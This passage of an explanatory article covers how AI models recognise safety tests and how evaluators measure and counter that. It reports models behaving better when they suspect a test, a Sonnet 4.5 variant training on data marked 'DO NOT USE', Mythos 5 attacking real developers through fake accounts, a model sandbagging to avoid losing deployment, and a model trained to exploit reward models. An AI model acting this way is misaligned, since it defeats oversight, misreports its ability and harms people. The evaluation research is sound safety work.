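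Anthropic's narrower measure comes from automated audits, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect on those choices. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the 43% how much worse, if at all, the model would behave outside a test.

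The 96% and 43% figures don't conflict, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. The figures also come from different scenarios.

A model can recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, also measures this unstated awareness. In about 29% of the main behavioral tests, internal signs of it appeared while the written reasoning didn't mention a test. The problem may grow as models need to write less. AISI found that, without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The news site Transformer reports that Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than its predecessor even though it writes less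 overall, so its true rate of awareness may be higher still.

*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* examined 32,000 responses from six models and found that test-like wording in a prompt was a more reliable predictor of changes in refusal rates than mentions of testing in the models' reasoning. The evidence is only a correlation, but it suggests that counting such mentions is a poor way to find out whether looking like a test affected the result.

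If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, excluding those runs leaves only 40 of 1,000 to study. If it misbehaved in 1% of unsuspecting runs, those 40 would probably contain no misbehavior. They would also probably overrepresent the scenarios that look least like tests. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason. According to a company passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often recognized the scenarios, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent behavior in real situations.

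### Suppressing test recognition inside the model

Researchers can also leave the scenario alone and suppress the model's internal recognition of it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment:

1. Find directions in the model's activations that seem to represent something like "this is a test". Some were features from a sparse autoencoder. Others were contrastive vectors, which researchers find by comparing activations on two groups of prompts, such as fictional and real scenarios.
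2. Run the model on a scenario that tempts it to misbehave, known as a honeypot, while pushing its activations away from one of these directions.
3. Count how often the model mentions a test and how often it misbehaves.
4. Repeat the procedure with randomly chosen features, pushed equally hard, to see how much any disturbance of that strength changes behavior.

The simplest version replaces the model's activations h at a layer with h − cv, where v is the chosen direction and the number c sets the strength. Unlike activation patching, this method uses nothing from a second run.

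Before suppressing the features, Anthropic compared the model's activity on honeypots at different points in training, which gave it reason to suspect some of them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" and another for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger over training. Both were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

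Suppressing the directions consistently reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test, but the effect on misbehavior varied. In some sets of scenarios, the rate of misbehavior stayed at zero. A separate experiment used 50 longer, automated audits. For at least two of the directions, suppression increased several kinds of concerning behavior, and the strongest effects were significantly larger than those of random features.

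One audit gave the model a competitive machine-learning task and 4.1 million samples of user data marked "DO NOT USE". The unmodified model left the data out. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained on the data and wrote that it was violating the policy, so it evidently still remembered the rule and understood the label. More generally, suppression made the model more likely to go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, but didn't make it pursue harmful goals of its own.

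Anthropic also ran the experiment on a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 from before training finished. This snapshot mentioned tests less often and misbehaved slightly more. Suppressing almost any of the directions the researchers tried eliminated these mentions, and misbehavior rose more than it did in the finished model. On one set of honeypots, the snapshot sometimes misbehaved more than the older Claude Sonnet 4. The finished model misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 even under the most effective suppression. Anthropic concludes that test recognition probably explains some of the improvement during training and that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on it.

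### What a change in behavior shows

The control with random features makes it unlikely that disturbing the model's activations was enough on its own to cause the misbehavior, but it doesn't show that the chosen direction represents only test recognition. Suppose a vector is the average of one direction for "this is a test" and another for "act ethically". Suppressing it would reduce mentions of testing and increase misbehavior, even if neither affected the other. Anthropic considers this unlikely but can't rule it out. The prompts used to make its contrastive vectors don't refer to good or bad behavior, and the features don't appear to encode ethics.

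Like activation patching, suppression can push the network into states it never reaches on its own, so a direction that changes behavior under suppression might contribute little in ordinary runs. Anthropic checked this on the earlier snapshot, because the finished model produced too few responses that didn't mention testing. It ran the snapshot on 100 honeypots, ten times each, and used the activity of four features to predict which responses would be bad. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehavior better than chance, but only weakly, so they account for a small part of the natural variation between runs. This is consistent with a larger effect under suppression. If test recognition is strong in nearly every run, it will explain little of the difference between runs, even if it matters in all of them.

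The model tended to misbehave more in settings where it mentioned tests less often, but it is unclear why. Recognizing the test internally might cause the model both to mention it and to behave well, or writing "this appears to be a test" might itself lead the model to behave well afterward. An evaluator could try to separate these explanations by deleting such sentences from the reasoning without editing the activations.

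Even if a model clearly behaves better because it recognizes a test, that doesn't prove it was trying to deceive its evaluators. Anthropic notes that recognizing a test could just remind the model of its ethical principles. Such a model isn't hiding a plan to behave worse, though it may still do so when nothing reminds it of those principles.

### What no change shows

Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment on later models, with mixed results. In one, suppression reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misbehavior. In Mythos Preview, it made some measures of alignment worse. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behavior only modestly.

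If suppressing a direction linked to test recognition doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may have good reasons for that behavior that don't depend on the test. Or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong direction. Anthropic suspects that some of its directions relate mainly to mentioning a test and others to recognizing it internally. Suppressing one of the first kind would stop the model from mentioning the test but not from recognizing it. Other parts of the network might also compensate, as backup attention heads do when researchers disable a name mover head.

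A null result therefore means more when researchers can show that the model no longer recognizes the test, for example because a separate probe finds no sign of recognition anywhere in the network. It isn't enough that the model writes about being tested less often. A positive control also helps, such as an earlier snapshot on which the same procedure did change behavior. Sonnet 4.5 has one, since suppressing recognition changed the snapshot's behavior more than the finished model's. This control is imperfect, because the finished model might represent tests differently.

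### Changing the test instead

Evaluators without access to a model's activations can change how much a scenario looks like a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one sentence to the start of a honeypot prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

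This is a counterfactual test, like deleting a hint, and it shows that an explicit statement about testing can change Fable 5.2's behavior a great deal. It doesn't show how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, because the model may already have suspected a test in the runs without the statement. The statement might also work as an instruction to behave well. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

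Another of peralice's observations is harder to explain as obedience to an instruction. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on the honeypots in a larger benchmark, while the next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose grading happened to have flaws, it exploited them. A model that avoids cheating only when the opportunity looks planted would behave this way, but one ordinary task isn't enough to show that Fable 5.2 is such a model.

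AISI instead tries to make its tests look real. It built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models there said they might be in a test much less often than they did in the standard version of the framework AISI used. The researchers also summarized tasks from their own use of Claude and used them in the simulation. If a model still recognizes the simulation when given a task from real use, it must be responding to something in the simulated surroundings.

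The best evidence that good behavior reflects a settled disposition comes from tests that a model couldn't recognize as tests, even in principle. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argues that parts of Anthropic's evaluation give the model so little context that it could easily meet the identical situation in real use. Sonnet 4.5 improved on those parts too, so test recognition can't be the main explanation for its better results. The argument is sound for those situations, but it extends less easily to blackmail and sabotage, because a convincing opportunity for either needs a lot of context, and that context makes the scenario look artificial.

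Outside evaluators have been more cautious. Fortune (2025) quotes Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as saying it could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. It also reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested.

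### When a suspected test excuses bad behavior

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It targeted real people who had no part in the test, and used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve the code.

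Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and it gave invalid justifications for this. If that belief were the reason for the attacks, Mythos 5 should not have attacked when it believed the targets were real. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

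The model may therefore have written that it was in a simulation to justify the attack, and not attacked because it believed so, much as the model in the cosine problem wrote a derivation to fit the hinted answer. But the direct questions were asked separately from the attacks, so the model might have judged the situation differently while it was working. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

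### Unable or unwilling

A model's score on a test of ability can be too low because the model holds back, or too high because it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) found that on a benchmark of hard web searches, the model in some cases worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

To test for sandbagging, evaluators give a model a reason to fail. They might ask it ten multiple-choice questions and let it come across a document saying that a high score will lead the developers to remove its knowledge of the subject. For comparison, they also ask the same questions without the document. If the score drops only when the document is present, the model had the ability and didn't use it. If the scores match, the model might lack the ability, or it might have held back both times.

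At the start of 2026, evidence of sandbagging came mostly from models prompted to do it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarizes an AISI report that found no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants on safety research and found no confirmed sabotage. But *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a later model, Meta's Muse Spark, underperformed on purpose in Apollo's tests to avoid losing its deployment, and that it named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

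A model could also hold back in ordinary work. Suppose a model seems to abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when asked to help with safety research. Evaluators could give it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. Suppose it then completes 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capability framing.

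Because the tasks match, a lack of skill can't easily explain a gap like this if there are enough items to rule out chance. But the gap would only partly identify the reason. The model might object to the work, for example if the task is to teach other models to evade monitors, or the safety framing might just lead it to a worse approach. An open refusal would remove the ambiguity because it wouldn't look like a failed attempt.

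The comparison would reveal even less about any single failure. This model fails 90 of 100 items under the safety framing. If the framing never helps, the model would have completed 6 of those 90 under the other framing and failed the other 84 anyway. An evaluator who picked one failure at random would have about a 7% chance of finding one that the framing caused. A monitor that reads one attempt at a time would have the same difficulty, and if the model invented obstacles, the monitor would also be reading misleading text.

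### Which tests find a model that holds back

Evaluators usually have no independent record of what a model can do, so they can't check whether a method for detecting sandbagging gave the right verdict. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game in which the true answer was known, and used it to evaluate ten detection methods. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify which ones, but couldn't do so reliably.

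Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. From answers alone, an evaluator can't distinguish a model that gets 40% of questions right from one that could get 80% right but makes plausible errors on purpose. Linear probes on the activations were more promising, but the first team had trained the models to behave in ways that could mislead simple probes.

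Better prompts didn't reliably bring out the hidden ability either, but a small amount of further training did. Training on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. One example can't teach a model the answers to a whole exam, so the models must already have had the knowledge.

However, recovering an ability through training doesn't prove that the model was unwilling to use it, because the same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. A model can fail to use knowledge it has because, for example, it misunderstands the answer format, and a demonstration fixes this without changing the model's intentions. Training is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for finding out why it didn't do it. That measurement is enough for an evaluator who only needs to know whether a model is dangerous.

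### Searching for a planted objective

A model can underperform or behave well in tests to serve a broader aim that it doesn't disclose. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could discover such an aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. To do this, they first trained it on invented documents that described these flaws, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws.

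The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents and had never earned it any reward. This is evidence that it aimed to please reward models, since a model with that aim would adopt any habit it believed they liked. If it had only learned a list of rewarded habits, it would have had no reason to add new ones. The two explanations predict different behavior in cases outside the training, so testing the model on those cases distinguished them, just as a wrong hint distinguishes copying from calculating.

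Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective its makers had planted. Three of them had access to its activations and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because the three successful teams received the training data along with the internals. That data included the documents that taught the model about the flaws, so a team could find the explanation by searching it. Only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck could also explain part of the difference. To measure what the internals add by themselves, the researchers would need to give teams the weights without the data, and use a model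 whose objective isn't spelled out in searchable documents.
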